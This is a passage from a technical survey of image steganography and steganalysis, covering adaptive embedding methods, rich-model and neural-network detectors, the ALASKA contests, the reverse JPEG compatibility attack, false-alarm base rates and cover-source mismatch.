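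HUGO had a weakness of this kind. Its counts ended at differences of 90, even though two neighbouring pixels can differ by as much as 255. Changes where the differences were larger than 90 did not affect the counts, so the program treated them as almost undetectable and made many of them. Later in 2011, Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub showed that this abrupt end left an irregularity in the counts around 90, and that a small detector could find HUGO's messages from those counts alone. Differences of that size occur mostly in images with strong texture and sharp contrasts. The small detector therefore worked better on textured images, although HUGO's design was based on the idea that texture protects a message.

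The simple repair is to extend HUGO's model to differences of 255, which removes the boundary. Holub and colleagues used this corrected setting in their later comparisons. They also drew a more general lesson from the episode about methods like Filler and Fridrich's, which adjusted costs automatically to make covers and stego objects as hard as possible to separate within a chosen set of features. Unless those features describe photographs completely, they warned, a method tuned this way can end up easier to detect, because the monitor can choose features outside the set.

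Later experiments confirmed that the order of moves matters. When researchers used one detector's output as the distortion function, the hidden messages were highly detectable unless the monitor had to commit to that detector in advance. Lower distortion did not guarantee better hiding. S-UNIWARD, one of HUGO's successors, normally treats the distortion from changing each pixel as independent of changes to its neighbours, which is only an approximation. A program that accounted for these interactions reduced the total distortion, but its messages were easier to detect.

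### WOW, S-UNIWARD, HILL and MiPOD

The rich models changed what designers looked for in a hiding place. A clean edge, such as the side of a pillar, has large differences between neighbouring pixels, so HUGO favoured changing pixels there. But pixels vary little along the edge, so a detector that predicts them in that direction can pick up the changes. In an example from Holub and colleagues, HUGO was very likely to change the edges of pillars and the horizontal lines above them.

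WOW, which Holub and Fridrich presented in 2012, avoids such edges. Its three filters measure how much the brightness varies horizontally, vertically and diagonally around each pixel. WOW tends to avoid changing a pixel if the content around it is predictable in even one of these directions, so the changes are concentrated in textures such as foliage or gravel. Unlike HUGO, it is not designed to preserve a particular set of statistics.

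S-UNIWARD simplifies the same idea. Let X be the cover and Y the stego image, and let $W^{(k)}_{uv}$ be the output of filter k at position (u, v). The distortion is the sum of the relative changes in all the outputs,

$$D(X,Y)=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\left|W^{(k)}_{uv}(X)-W^{(k)}_{uv}(Y)\right|}{s+\left|W^{(k)}_{uv}(X)\right|}$$

where s is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose s is 1 and a change shifts a filter's output by 0.5. If the original output was 1, as in a smooth area, this adds 0.25 to the distortion. If it was 24, it adds only 0.02. The change is expensive as soon as one of the three outputs is small. The same formula works for JPEG files, because the program can decompress the image before and after a change and compare the two versions.

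Holub and colleagues tested these methods with the rich model and an ensemble on 10,000 photographs from eight cameras. WOW and S-UNIWARD were about equally hard to detect, and both were clearly harder to detect than HUGO. Plus-or-minus-one hiding that ignored the image content did poorly at every payload. At 0.4 bits per pixel, the detector's average error against S-UNIWARD was about 20%.

HILL, which Bin Li and colleagues published in 2014, made costs vary more gradually from one pixel to the next. It finds unpredictable areas with a single filter, then averages the results over neighbouring pixels twice. A smooth-looking pixel in the middle of foliage therefore gets a low cost, like its neighbours. The changes cluster in textured areas instead of following every small variation in the picture.

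In 2016, MiPOD, by Vahid Sedighi, Rémi Cogranne and Fridrich, replaced the hand-made costs with a calculation of detectability. It treats the noise in each pixel as a bell curve whose standard deviation σ it estimates from nearby pixels. The likelihood ratio for plus-or-minus-one changes at a small rate β implies that each pixel contributes evidence of hiding in proportion to β²/σ⁴. At the same rate of change, a pixel with σ = 15 contributes 1/625 as much evidence as one with σ = 3. MiPOD chooses the rates that minimise the total evidence across the image for a given payload. The designer no longer has to guess what is detectable, but the result depends on whether bell curves describe the noise in real photographs well enough.

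Adaptive methods also made it harder to estimate the length of a hidden message, which RS analysis could do for simple overwriting. Kaziakhmedov, Dworetzky and Fridrich found in *Analyzing Quantitative Detectors for Content-Adaptive Steganography* that an estimator may not respond to adaptive hiding at all when the payload is small. It begins to respond only when the payload is so large that changes spill into areas where they are easier to detect, and the payload size at which this happens depends on the image.

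Colour images exposed a weakness of the adaptive approach. A colour photograph consists of a red, a green and a blue image with similar textures, so an adaptive program that treats them separately tends to change the same pixels in all three. *Rich model for Steganalysis of color images* extends the co-occurrence counts across the three colours, which seems to hurt adaptive methods much more than others. The extension gave the greatest advantage in photographs with traces of colour interpolation, the step in which most cameras calculate two of each pixel's three colour values from its neighbours.

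### Does a public placement rule help the monitor?

Adaptive placement is partly predictable, unlike random placement. Anyone who has the code can run its calculations on the suspect image and see which pixels the program would probably have changed, because changing pixel values by one barely affects the results. In theory, this should make detection easier. Suppose that all the changes fall in a tenth of the pixels. A detector that adds up evidence from the whole image also adds up the random variation of the other nine tenths. If it ignores those pixels, its signal-to-noise ratio roughly triples, assuming every pixel contributes about equally to the variation.

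The BOSS winners, Fridrich, Kodovský and colleagues, write in *Steganalysis of content-adaptive steganography in spatial domain* (2011) that one aim of their attack was to better understand public placement rules. But the rich model they used gathered statistics from all pixels alike.

Holub and colleagues tested the idea directly on their own method. In the first version of S-UNIWARD, the constant s was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and served only to avoid division by zero. Because s was so small, the costs varied with tiny variations in the picture, and the probabilities of change formed alternating streaks of high and low values, even where the content varied gradually. The rich model could not detect these streaks because it pooled all the pixels.

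A detector with only 63 features estimated the probability that each pixel had been changed, assuming a payload of 0.4 bits per pixel. It then sorted pairs of horizontal neighbours into three groups: both pixels unlikely to change, both likely, or one of each. For each group, it counted how often each difference between the two pixels occurred. The pairs that the embedding program had probably left alone served as a reference for the others. At 0.4 bits per pixel, the detector's average error was 2%, compared with 20% for the rich model, which used 34,671 features.

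Holub and colleagues then raised s to 1, which smoothed out the streaks. The error of the 63 features rose to 45%, close to guessing, while the rich model's error stayed at about 20%. Adding the 63 features to the rich model no longer improved it. In this test, knowing the placement rule helped detection a great deal when the rule was badly designed, but almost not at all once it was repaired.

The 63 simple counts make limited use of this knowledge. In 2014, Tomáš Denemark and colleagues built the estimated probabilities into the rich model. The original model adds one to a count whenever a certain sequence of four residuals occurs. Theirs adds the highest probability of change among the four pixels, so sequences in areas the program was unlikely to change add almost nothing. Even rough estimates of the probabilities substantially improved detection of the adaptive methods they tried. Methods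 appeared to be more vulnerable the more they concentrated their changes. A public rule therefore does help the monitor, and a sender who expects this has to place some changes in areas that look less safe.

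## Neural-network detectors and the two ALASKA contests

Designers of rich models chose every filter and every count by hand, and training determined only the weights of the final classifier. A neural network learns the filters and the classifier together from labelled covers and stego objects. When researchers first tried this on hidden messages, neural networks were already the best tool for recognising objects in photographs, but that task requires almost the opposite of what a monitor needs.

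### Faint noise in a network built for objects

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. The sums form a new grid, and the next layer applies its own filters to that grid. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce errors on the labelled images. Networks for object recognition shrink these grids early. Pooling replaces each small block of values with its average or maximum, and a stride of two makes a filter skip every other position. Both save computation, and objects remain recognizable at half the resolution.

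Pooling weakens the traces of a hidden message more than the visible content of an image. If hiding raises one pixel in a block of four by one grey level and lowers another by one, the block's average doesn't change. If the changes are independent, averaging four pixels cuts their variance to a quarter but preserves the brightness of a wall or a sky. Yousfi's *Modern Steganalysis* compares pooling to a low-pass filter, which keeps gradual variation and weakens the rapid variation that contains the hidden signal.

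The first remedy was to borrow the noise residuals of rich models. A high-pass filter computes them in one step. One common example has the weights

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&2&-1\\2&-4&2\\-1&2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its output is zero wherever the brightness is constant or rises evenly. If hiding a message raises the middle pixel of such a patch from 104 to 105, the output changes from 0 to −4.

Tan and Li built the first neural detector in 2014, with 40 high-pass filters at the input. According to Luo and colleagues, it did about as well as the 686 SPAM features. In 2015 Qian and colleagues built a convolutional network that began with a single high-pass filter, whose weights stayed fixed during training. *Deep Learning for Image Steganography and Steganalysis* (Yousfi, 2022) recounts that they found the network would not train without this fixed filter.

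Xu-Net (2016) took the absolute values of its first layer's outputs, which treats a residual of −2 like one of 2, and limited the range of values in its early layers. Luo and colleagues call it the first network to outperform rich models, although elsewhere in their survey they also rank Qian's network above rich models. Ye-Net (2017) started from 30 of the rich model's filters and clipped values at a threshold, much as rich models do with their residuals. Yousfi calls its gain over Xu-Net drastic.

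In 2018 Mehdi Boroumand and colleagues introduced SRNet, a network without hand-made filters. It keeps the image at full resolution until the eighth layer, so it can learn to extract noise before any averaging. The outputs of its seventh layer resemble the noise residuals and edge maps that the designers of rich models had produced deliberately. SRNet has about 4.8 million adjustable weights, compared with 30,000 in Xu-Net, and takes three to four days to train.

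Yousfi compared SRNet with DCTR, a set of rich-model features for JPEG files, on the same greyscale photographs. J-UNIWARD, the JPEG version of S-UNIWARD, had hidden 0.4 bits per nonzero coefficient in each. For files that used one camera's own table of rounding steps, close to quality 75, the average error was 27.5% for DCTR and 6.4% for SRNet. Across 14 such tables, DCTR's error was at least 23.7% and SRNet's was at most 13.1%. An unfamiliar table also increased SRNet's error less. When Yousfi trained both detectors on the nearest standard quality instead of the camera's own table, SRNet's error rose only to 6.6%, while DCTR's rose to 35.4%.

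Part of the networks' advantage is that they can react to a strong trace in one small area of an image. A rich model adds up its counts over the whole image, so such a trace contributes little to the total. Yousfi tested this by copying the most suspicious 8-by-8 blocks of a stego image into the clean original and checking whether the detector flagged the result. Some traces of J-MiPOD, the JPEG version of MiPOD, were strong enough to detect in a single block.

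Knowing the likely embedding positions helped networks, as it had helped rich models. Several groups gave the network both the image and the estimated probability of change at each position. Estimating these probabilities requires the hiding program's placement rule, which a monitor may not have. Ren and colleagues therefore trained a second network to work out the likely positions while the first learned to detect messages. Luo and colleagues report that another design, by Wu and colleagues, learned the positions without prior knowledge and still detected messages significantly better.

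### ALASKA 1

The BOSS contest used one hiding method, one payload and greyscale images of one size. In *The ALASKA Steganalysis Challenge*, Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas (2019) describe a successor they designed around the constraints of a forensic investigator, who cannot choose which images to examine. It ran from September 2018 to March 2019.

The organisers supplied 50,000 raw photographs and scripts that converted them into colour JPEG files. The scripts resized, sharpened or denoised the pictures at random and saved them at quality factors from 60 to 100. Four programs hid the messages in the brightness channel and both colour channels. J-UNIWARD produced 40% of the stego images, UED 30%, and EBS and nsF5 (a later version of F5) 15% each. The payload varied between images.

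Competitors ordered 5,000 test images by how likely each seemed to carry a hidden message, instead of giving a yes or no for each, so the organisers could draw the whole ROC curve. The organisers ranked teams by their missed detection rate at 5% false alarms. To keep teams from using their scores to work out the answers, they let each team submit a new ordering only every four hours and based the displayed score on a random 80% of the images.

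Andreas Westfeld nevertheless achieved a perfect score while other teams were still downloading the data. He had noticed that the stego files had different timestamps from the covers, and that the website mishandled invalid entries. A careless sender could give a message away the same way, but the score did not measure anyone's ability to analyse images.

The organisers reported on the contest in a blog, ALASKA (2019). By early November the best team was missing 55% of the stego images. On 10 November a team from Binghamton University, home of the BOSS winners, entered with a miss rate of 43.8%, which it cut to 37.5% ten days later and 25.2% by the end. The runner-up, Shenzhen University, missed 51.6%. When each team's threshold was set to catch half of the stego images, Binghamton flagged 0.71% of the innocent ones and Shenzhen 5.86%. In November, the images that Binghamton ranked as most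 and least suspicious overlapped by only about 35% with those of its three closest rivals, so its detector apparently relied on different evidence.

Even a detector with the winning score would make many false accusations. The Binghamton team noticed that only about a tenth of the test images at each quality factor seemed to carry a message. If 500 of the 5,000 test images did, the detector would correctly flag 374 of them and wrongly flag 225 of the other 4,500.

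### How the winners handled several hiding methods

In *Breaking ALASKA*, Yousfi, Butora and colleagues (2019) trained a separate SRNet detector for each quality factor from 60 to 98. They also had to detect four different hiding programs. Detectors specialised for one program behaved unpredictably on images from the other three. The best solution was a network that classified each image as innocent or as altered by one of the four programs. The team added the four probabilities of alteration to get a single measure of suspicion.

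Because of memory limits, the team trained on tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, although the contest images measured between 512 and 1,024 pixels a side. For a full image, they computed the average, variance, minimum and maximum of the features SRNet extracted and passed these to a second, smaller network, which made the final classification. They also began training with twice the normal payload so that SRNet could learn from easier examples first.

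All the competitors did poorly on nsF5, the oldest of the four programs. In a later test on ALASKA images of quality 95, SRNet missed 71% of the nsF5 images at 5% false alarms, but only 18% of the J-UNIWARD images. Yousfi traced the problem to the network's input. Embedding with nsF5 disturbs how often each coefficient value occurs, but SRNet received decompressed pixels and could not recover these counts from them. An older rich model that counted the coefficients directly had an average error of 4.2% on BOSS-type images of quality 100 with 0.2 bits per nonzero coefficient, compared with 13.9% for SRNet.

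Yousfi fixed this by converting the coefficients into a stack of yes-or-no grids. The first grid marks every zero, the second marks every coefficient of size one, and so on. Averaging a grid gives the share of coefficients with that value, which lets the network count them. A detector that combined this input with SRNet had an error of 2.0% on the same images, and on the ALASKA images it missed 34% of nsF5 messages instead of 71%. SRNet alone was far better than rich models at detecting most methods, but it missed a trace that a table of counts would have revealed.

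### The attack on JPEGs of quality 99 and 100

For the two highest quality factors, the winners found a different kind of evidence, which Butora and Fridrich explain in *Reverse JPEG Compatibility Attack*. Software that writes a JPEG file usually starts from whole-number brightness values. It transforms each block of 64 values into 64 coefficients, divides each coefficient by its step size and rounds the result. At quality 100 every step size is one, so rounding moves a coefficient by at most half a unit. Decompression reverses the transform and spreads these small errors over the block, so each pixel ends up near its original whole number, for example at 104.2 instead of 104.

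Cogranne (2020), in *Selection-channel-aware reverse JPEG compatibility for highly reliable steganalysis of JPEG Images*, writes this as

$$\tilde{x}=x+D^{-1}(q\odot\varepsilon)$$

where $x$ stands for the 64 original pixels, $\tilde{x}$ for the decompressed ones, $\varepsilon$ for the rounding errors of the coefficients, $q$ for the step sizes and $D^{-1}$ for the reverse transform. The symbol $\odot$ means that each error is multiplied by its own step size. Errors spread evenly between −½ and ½ have a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The transform preserves the sum of the squares, so at quality 100 the errors in the pixels have the same variance.

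If a hiding program changes one coefficient in the block by one, it adds 1 to the block's expected sum of squared errors, or 1/64 per pixel. The average squared error rises from 0.083 to 0.099. The monitor does not know the original pixels, but it can measure the average squared distance from each decompressed value to the nearest whole number. This average captures only part of the rise, because a pixel with an error above one half is closer to the wrong whole number. Over thousands of blocks, the remaining difference is still easy to detect.

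This test works against any hiding method that changes coefficients. The picture's content does not affect the calculation, so the test works equally well in sky and gravel, and an adaptive program gains little by placing its changes in textured areas. The test stops working at lower quality factors because the step sizes are too large. At quality 90 they run from 2 to 24 in the standard table for brightness, and errors can exceed a whole grey level. The decompressed values then lie at practically random distances from the nearest whole number, with or without a message.

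In the contest, the winners gave SRNet the rounding errors instead of the image and reached 99.99% accuracy at quality 100. The results at quality 99 were much weaker. In a later test with J-UNIWARD at 0.05 bits per nonzero coefficient, the average error was 0.5% at quality 100 and 20.1% at quality 99.

Cogranne returned to the simple average but gave more weight to blocks that the hiding program was likely to change. On quality 100 images with an average of 340 changed coefficients, the detection rate at 0.1% false alarms rose from 43.5% to 97.3%. A monitor who did not know the program could roughly estimate which blocks were likely to change from the size of their coefficients, and still detect 94.4%. Cogranne could also calculate in advance the threshold for a desired false alarm rate. On two large image collections, the actual rate matched the calculated one even at rates below one false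 alarm in 10,000 images.

That match depends on correct assumptions about how innocent files were made. Butora, Bas and Cogranne later showed, in *Analysis and Mitigation of the False Alarms of the Reverse JPEG Compatibility*, that a different JPEG compressor can raise the variance by itself, so the test flags innocent images. The test's scope is also limited. In *Extending the Reverse JPEG Compatibility Attack to Double Compressed Images*, Butora and Fridrich (2021) report that images of quality 99 or higher make up 18% of those on the photo-sharing site Flickr. They extended the attack to images compressed twice, provided the first quality factor was at least 93 and the second was no lower than the first.

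### ALASKA 2

The second contest took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The organisers supplied 75,000 covers, a third each at quality factors 75, 90 and 95, along with three stego versions of every cover, made with J-UNIWARD, J-MiPOD and UERD. The payload averaged 0.4 bits per nonzero coefficient, but textured images carried more and smooth ones less, so that all were about equally hard to detect. Teams again ranked 5,000 test images. They saw their scores on 1,000 of them during the contest, and the organisers kept the other 4,000 for a private ranking.

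The score gave extra weight to performance at low false alarm rates. Let $F(y)$ be the false alarm rate at which a detector finds a share $y$ of the stego images. The score is then

$$\frac{1}{1.4}\left[\,2\int_0^{0.4}\bigl(1-F(y)\bigr)\,dy+\int_{0.4}^{1}\bigl(1-F(y)\bigr)\,dy\right]$$

The 40% of stego images that a detector finds with the fewest false alarms count double in the score. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.59.

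Nearly all the top teams started with networks already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and trained them further on the contest's images. *ImageNet Pre-trained CNNs for JPEG Steganalysis*, by Yousfi, Butora and colleagues, describes a prize-winning entry of this type. In its comparison, SRNet scored 0.893 with its usual training and 0.923 with an improved procedure, while five pre-trained networks scored between 0.932 and 0.939. The hardest hiding method to detect varied with JPEG quality. The largest pre-trained network scored 0.988 against J-MiPOD at quality 75 but only 0.860 at quality 95, where J-UNIWARD was easier to detect.

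An adaptive program chooses where to make its changes of one grey level according to the picture's content, so a detector has to model what noise normally looks like in foliage, in fabric or along a sharpened edge. ImageNet contains pictures from many cameras, processed in many ways, and Yousfi and colleagues conjecture that the networks learned these patterns while being trained to name the objects in those pictures. SRNet had to learn the patterns from the contest's images alone.

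Their results on the ALASKA 1 images support this explanation. ALASKA 1 has twice as many images for each quality factor, and the advantage of pre-training largely disappeared there. Against J-UNIWARD, the pre-trained network had an average error of 5.0%, slightly worse than SRNet's 4.6%. Pre-training therefore seems to help mainly when cover and stego examples are scarce.

Early downsampling still hurt the pre-trained networks' performance. The winner of ALASKA 2 used a network called SE-ResNet. In Yousfi's tests, the standard SE-ResNet scored 0.877, well below SRNet, but removing the stride and pooling from its first stage raised the score to 0.942. The modified network needed about 15 times as much computation per image. Yousfi and colleagues also found that adding an averaging step near the input of another network lowered its score from 0.935 to 0.845.

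Yousfi and colleagues also found that a single pre-trained network could handle all three quality factors about as well as versions specialised in one. The quality factor determines the step sizes, and so how both the natural noise and the hidden changes look, which is why the ALASKA 1 winners had spent so much time training separate detectors. Yousfi later found that one SRNet could cover a range of quality factors with little loss, as long as corresponding step sizes differed by no more than about twofold. Between qualities 75 and 95 they differ about fivefold, and SRNet did worse when it had to learn all three of the contest's quality factors together.

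### What the contests did not test

The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *ALASKA 2 Steganalysis Challenge* (2020) criticises the field's reliance on specific datasets and calls real-world use of the best current techniques "hardly possible". The BOSS collection, long the standard dataset, contains 10,000 greyscale photographs that have been shrunk. Luo and colleagues warn that shrinking leaves artefacts and makes neighbouring pixels behave differently from those in natural images.

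Such a benchmark can also change which detector appears best. EfficientNet, one of the pre-trained networks that beat SRNet on the ALASKA 2 images, did less well against SRNet on the BOSS images. Yousfi attributed this to the heavy reduction in size, and found that adding full-resolution layers significantly improved EfficientNet's results.

The ALASKA images were much more varied, but the contests still gave competitors knowledge that a monitor often lacks. Every hiding method in the test set also appeared in the training data, and payloads followed the same rule in both sets. A team could therefore win without being able to detect an unfamiliar hiding program.

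The teams didn't have to choose a threshold either. They submitted rankings, and the organisers, who knew which images were innocent, found the threshold that would flag 5% of those images. A monitor without labelled images from the same source has to set the threshold without measuring the false alarm rate, which may turn out very different from the one intended. After the first contest, the organisers concluded that much of the work towards robust detection remained, because the classifiers' results were uneven across different kinds of images.

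### Hiding methods trained against detectors

Neural detectors also gave senders a new tool. A sender with a copy of the detector can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect its output. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights, but the sender keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

ADV-EMB, published in 2019, combines this with an ordinary adaptive program. It first hides part of the message in a random share of the pixels at the usual costs. For the remaining pixels, it adjusts the costs to favour changes that make the detector less likely to flag the image. If the detector still flags it, the program starts again and adjusts the costs of a larger share of the pixels. As with other adaptive programs, the recipient does not need to know the costs.

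Retraining a detector on the new images can often restore its accuracy. Luo and colleagues describe an early method of this kind that reliably evaded its target network but stopped working once the monitor retrained that network. They therefore insist that designers test such methods against a retrained detector or a different one. Later methods try to anticipate the retraining. In the min-max strategy, the sender prepares several versions of a stego image, tests each against several detectors and sends the version whose highest suspicion score from any detector is lowest.

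Other researchers let a network learn where to place changes from scratch. One network assigns each pixel a probability of change, a second learns to distinguish the altered images from covers, and the two train against each other. The first such system, ASDL-GAN (2017), gradually learned to concentrate changes in textured areas, as human designers had done, but it was easier to detect than S-UNIWARD. UT-GAN surpassed S-UNIWARD two years later. Steg-GMAN (2023) trained its hiding network against several detectors at once. In each round, it used the strongest detector to improve the hiding network and updated the weakest. Luo and colleagues conclude that the best learned methods are now harder to detect than those with hand-designed costs.

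The monitor can add such images to the training data, but this fails against newer and more sophisticated attacks. It can also combine a network with hand-designed features, which may still reveal changes that the sender chose to deceive the network. Another option is to look for signs of the manipulation in how the detector responds to small changes in the image.

By 2024, several detectors used convolution in their early layers and attention, the mechanism central to language models, in their later ones. The first of these for greyscale images, CVTStegNet (2022), performed about as well as SRNet. Building a good detector from attention alone remained difficult. Other work made detectors smaller; CALPA-Net, for example, reduces SRNet-type networks to about 70,000 weights with little loss of accuracy. According to Luo and colleagues, detectors still have two major weaknesses: they miss very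 small payloads, and their accuracy can drop to chance when images differ from the training data.

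## Searches of real image collections: false alarms and unfamiliar sources

Someone who searches the internet for hidden messages doesn't know whether there are any to find, whereas competitors in the contests knew that some of their test images carried messages. In 2001, news reports claimed that terrorist groups were hiding messages in pictures online, and eBay auctions came under suspicion. Niels Provos, who designed OutGuess, and his University of Michigan colleague Peter Honeyman decided to look for such messages.

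### Two million pictures from eBay

In *Hide and Seek* (2003), Provos and Honeyman describe a program they wrote that followed links from eBay auctions and downloaded more than two million JPEG images. They took another million from an archive of Usenet, a network of discussion groups. A second program, Stegdetect, tested every image for traces of three popular hiding programs: JSteg, JPHide and an early version of OutGuess. All three overwrote lowest bits in some form, so the statistical tests of the time could detect them.

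Stegdetect missed fewer than 10% of JSteg messages longer than 150 bytes, but nearly all of those shorter than 50 bytes. It missed at least 20% of JPHide messages and about 60% of OutGuess messages. It flagged 1% of the eBay images for JPHide, 0.1% for OutGuess and 0.003% for JSteg. The JPHide rate on Usenet was about twice as high. The article gives inconsistent totals for the flagged eBay images, with over 1% in one place and about 17,000 images, which would be at most 0.85%, in another.

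An alarm meant only that an image looked suspicious, so Provos and Honeyman tried to extract the messages. All three hiding programs used a password that the user chose and stored a short header with details such as the message's length, so anyone who guessed a password could check whether it produced a sensible header. A third program tried about 850,000 words from several languages on the eBay images. For the Usenet images, it used a larger list of 1.8 million entries, including four-digit PINs and short phrases. About 60 computers worked on the eBay images and 230 on the Usenet images, at up to 870,000 guesses per second.

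To check that the system worked, Provos and Honeyman planted images with known passwords in every batch, and the search recovered those passwords. It found no other hidden message.

Provos and Honeyman suggested that the senders might all have chosen strong passwords, posted their images elsewhere, used other programs, or sent messages too short to detect. They doubted that strong passwords could be the whole explanation, because an earlier study had found that a dictionary attack could guess nearly 25% of passwords.

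These figures allow a rough estimate of what the search rules out. Suppose Stegdetect has an 80% chance of flagging a JPHide message, and the password has a 25% chance of being on the list. The search then has a 20% chance of finding the message. If the collection had contained 14 such messages, the chance of finding none would have been 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. The collection is therefore unlikely to have held more than a dozen or so, provided the senders chose their passwords independently. But if one sender had posted a hundred images with the same strong password, the search would have missed them all. It also could not have found messages hidden with programs that Stegdetect did not recognise. Provos and Honeyman concluded that either they had looked in the wrong place or steganography was not widely used on the internet.

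### Why most alarms are false

If hidden messages are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Let π be the share of images that carry a message, α the false alarm rate and β the missed detection rate. The share of alarms that are correct is then

$$\frac{\pi(1-\beta)}{\pi(1-\beta)+(1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

The winning detector in ALASKA 1 caught 74.8% of stego images at a false alarm rate of 5%. If a monitor ran it on a million images, 100 of which carried hidden messages, it would flag about 75 of those and 49,995 of the others, so only about one alarm in 670 would be correct.

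Even if the detector caught every hidden message, only about one alarm in 500 would be correct, which is barely an improvement. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the detector still caught 74.8% of stego images but flagged only one innocent image in 13,400, half of its alarms would be correct. This is why Provos and Honeyman accepted a high miss rate for OutGuess.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common hidden messages are in the images being searched. *Cover-aware Steganalysis* describes an investigator who finds steganography programs and thousands of images on a suspect's computer, and has a detector that catches 95% of images with hidden messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If one image in ten carries a message, 68% of the alarms are correct, but if one in a thousand does, only about 2% are. *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels*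 puts uploads to Facebook at 300 million photos a day. At that volume, a detector that wrongly flags one innocent image in a million would still flag about 300 innocent photos daily.

### Aiming for one false alarm in a million

In *Towards dependable steganalysis* (2015), Pevný and Ker aimed for a false alarm rate of one in a million. Measuring a rate that low requires millions of innocent images, because a test on a few thousand would probably show no false alarms. They used photographs from Flickr, all saved at JPEG quality 80. Their test set contained 4,062,128 covers and 407,417 stego images from about 43,000 users. The stego images carried 0.5 bits per nonzero coefficient, hidden with nsF5.

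The first detector was an ensemble of the kind that had won the BOSS contest, using 22,510 features. It missed only 0.13% of the stego images and flagged 0.91% of the covers. Its average error of about 0.5% would look excellent in a contest, but it raised nearly 37,000 false alarms. If one image in 10,000 were stego, only about one alarm in 92 would be correct.

The thresholds caused part of the problem. Each classifier in a standard ensemble uses the threshold that minimises its average error, and the ensemble decides by majority vote. Pevný and Ker instead set all the classifiers to the same false alarm rate and adjusted the number of votes needed for an alarm. False alarms fell to 0.033%, or about one in 3,100, but the ensemble now missed 46% of the stego images.

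They also changed the training objective to minimise the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches half of the stego images. The number of false alarms jumps as images cross the threshold, which makes it hard to minimise directly, so training requires a smooth penalty instead. The usual squared penalty grows in both directions, so it also penalises the covers that look least like stego images, which wastes training effort on images that nobody would flag. An exponential penalty rises steeply for covers that resemble stego images and almost vanishes for the rest.

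The exponential penalty made classifiers more likely to fit chance patterns in the training images. Pevný and Ker limited this by giving each of 300 classifiers only 100 randomly chosen features. The ensemble flagged about 226 of the four million covers, or one in 18,000, and missed 51% of the stego images. If one image in 10,000 contained hidden data, nearly half of the ensemble's alarms would be correct.

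This was still more than 50 times the rate they had aimed for, even though the hiding method was easy to detect. Pevný and Ker called it "lousy, very high-bit rate" steganography. Monitors can set very low false-alarm rates more dependably if they know the statistical properties of innocent images. Levecque, Klein and colleagues take this approach at JPEG quality 100, where a simple statistic has a well-understood distribution in covers, as in Cogranne's test of rounding errors.

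### Cover-source mismatch

A detector's measured false alarm rate applies only to images like those in the test. *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis* (Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne, 2024) defines a cover source as all the steps and settings that produce an image, from the camera's sensor to the final compression. Mismatch is the statistical difference between two sources, and how much it degrades detection also depends on the detector.

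Machine learning generally has some trouble with unfamiliar data. A program that recognises dogs can often cope with a new camera because the dog is still plain to see. But the traces of a hidden message are so faint that innocent images from two sources often differ from each other far more than a cover differs from its stego version. A detector can therefore classify every innocent image from a new source as containing a hidden message. In one study that Mallet and colleagues cite, a change of camera raised a detector's error from 15% to the level of guessing.

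*The Effect of the JPEG Implementation* lists causes that researchers have examined, including the sensor, its light sensitivity (the ISO setting), colour interpolation, white balance, other colour adjustments, editing software and compression quality. These causes often occur together. In the BOSS contest, the unfamiliar camera had already saved its pictures as JPEG files, while the organisers had produced the training images from raw sensor data. The camera alone may therefore not explain the winners' false alarms.

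Giboulot, Bas and colleagues (2022), in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*, separated these causes. For each source, they built a set of 10,000 covers and 10,000 stego images made with J-UNIWARD. They trained EfficientNet, one of the strong networks from ALASKA 2, on 70% of one set, then tested it on the held-out 30% of every set.

Changing the camera between training and testing, and with it the ISO setting, usually raised the average error by more than five percentage points. The effect could depend heavily on which camera supplied the training images. A network trained on images from a high-quality Nikon had an error of 1.6% on that camera's images and 33.9% on an iPad's. A network trained on the iPad's images had an error of 5.1% on the Nikon's and 10.2% on the iPad's own. The Nikon's images contain little noise, so hidden messages are easy to detect in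 them, but a network trained on them apparently learns little about detecting messages in noisier images.

Other experiments changed one thing at a time. When the camera and scenes stayed the same but the ISO setting changed from 640 in training to 160 in testing, the error was 20.2% instead of 10.5%. Training on smooth images and testing on textured ones raised the error by as much as 12.5 percentage points.

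Processing had by far the largest effect. Giboulot and colleagues trained a network on heavily denoised photographs from one Canon camera, and its error on similar photographs was 0.1%. They then tested it on the same scenes from the same camera, converted from raw data by simpler software without denoising. Its error rose to 50%, no better than guessing, although a network trained on such images had an error of only 1.5%. They chose the best threshold for each test, so a different threshold would not have lowered the error. *Steganalysis into the Wild* similarly concludes that processing defines a source more than the sensor does. The effect varies by camera, however, and with the Nikon no change of processing added more than 21 percentage points to the error.

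### Remedies for mismatch

The obvious remedy is to train on images from many sources. Giboulot and colleagues tried this with training sets of the same size as before, divided equally among the kinds of processing. It worked well: the error was at most six percentage points higher than that of a network trained on the matching source. In earlier work with rich models, they had found that a mixture needed many more training images to compete with training on the matching source.

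But every kind of processing in those tests also appeared in the mixture. Photographers can combine and adjust editing steps in so many ways that real images will often come from a source the mixture lacks. Adding more images from the wrong sources doesn't fill that gap, and it may force a compromise, because a pattern that signals a hidden message in one source can be normal in another. *Steganalysis with cover-source mismatch* gives another reason to doubt that the size of the training set is decisive. By selecting features, its ensemble achieved the best results of its time with a training set one hundredth the size the previous best method needed.

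Another strategy is to train on the known source that most resembles the suspect images, but this works only if a close enough match exists. *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, TADA, that instead creates a new training source to fit the suspect images. TADA relies on the noise in photographs. Sensor noise is initially independent from pixel to pixel. Denoising makes neighbouring pixels' noise more alike, and sharpening pushes it in opposite directions, so the correlations reveal something about how the picture was processed.

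TADA starts with raw photographs from a public collection and several hundred suspect images, which need not be labelled as innocent or not. It applies a small grid of weights to the raw photographs and compresses them with the same table of rounding steps as the suspect images. It then compares noise residuals from the two sets and adjusts the weights until the residuals vary in similar ways. A further penalty keeps the adapted photographs realistic. The monitor then hides messages in copies of the adapted photographs and trains a detector on the results.

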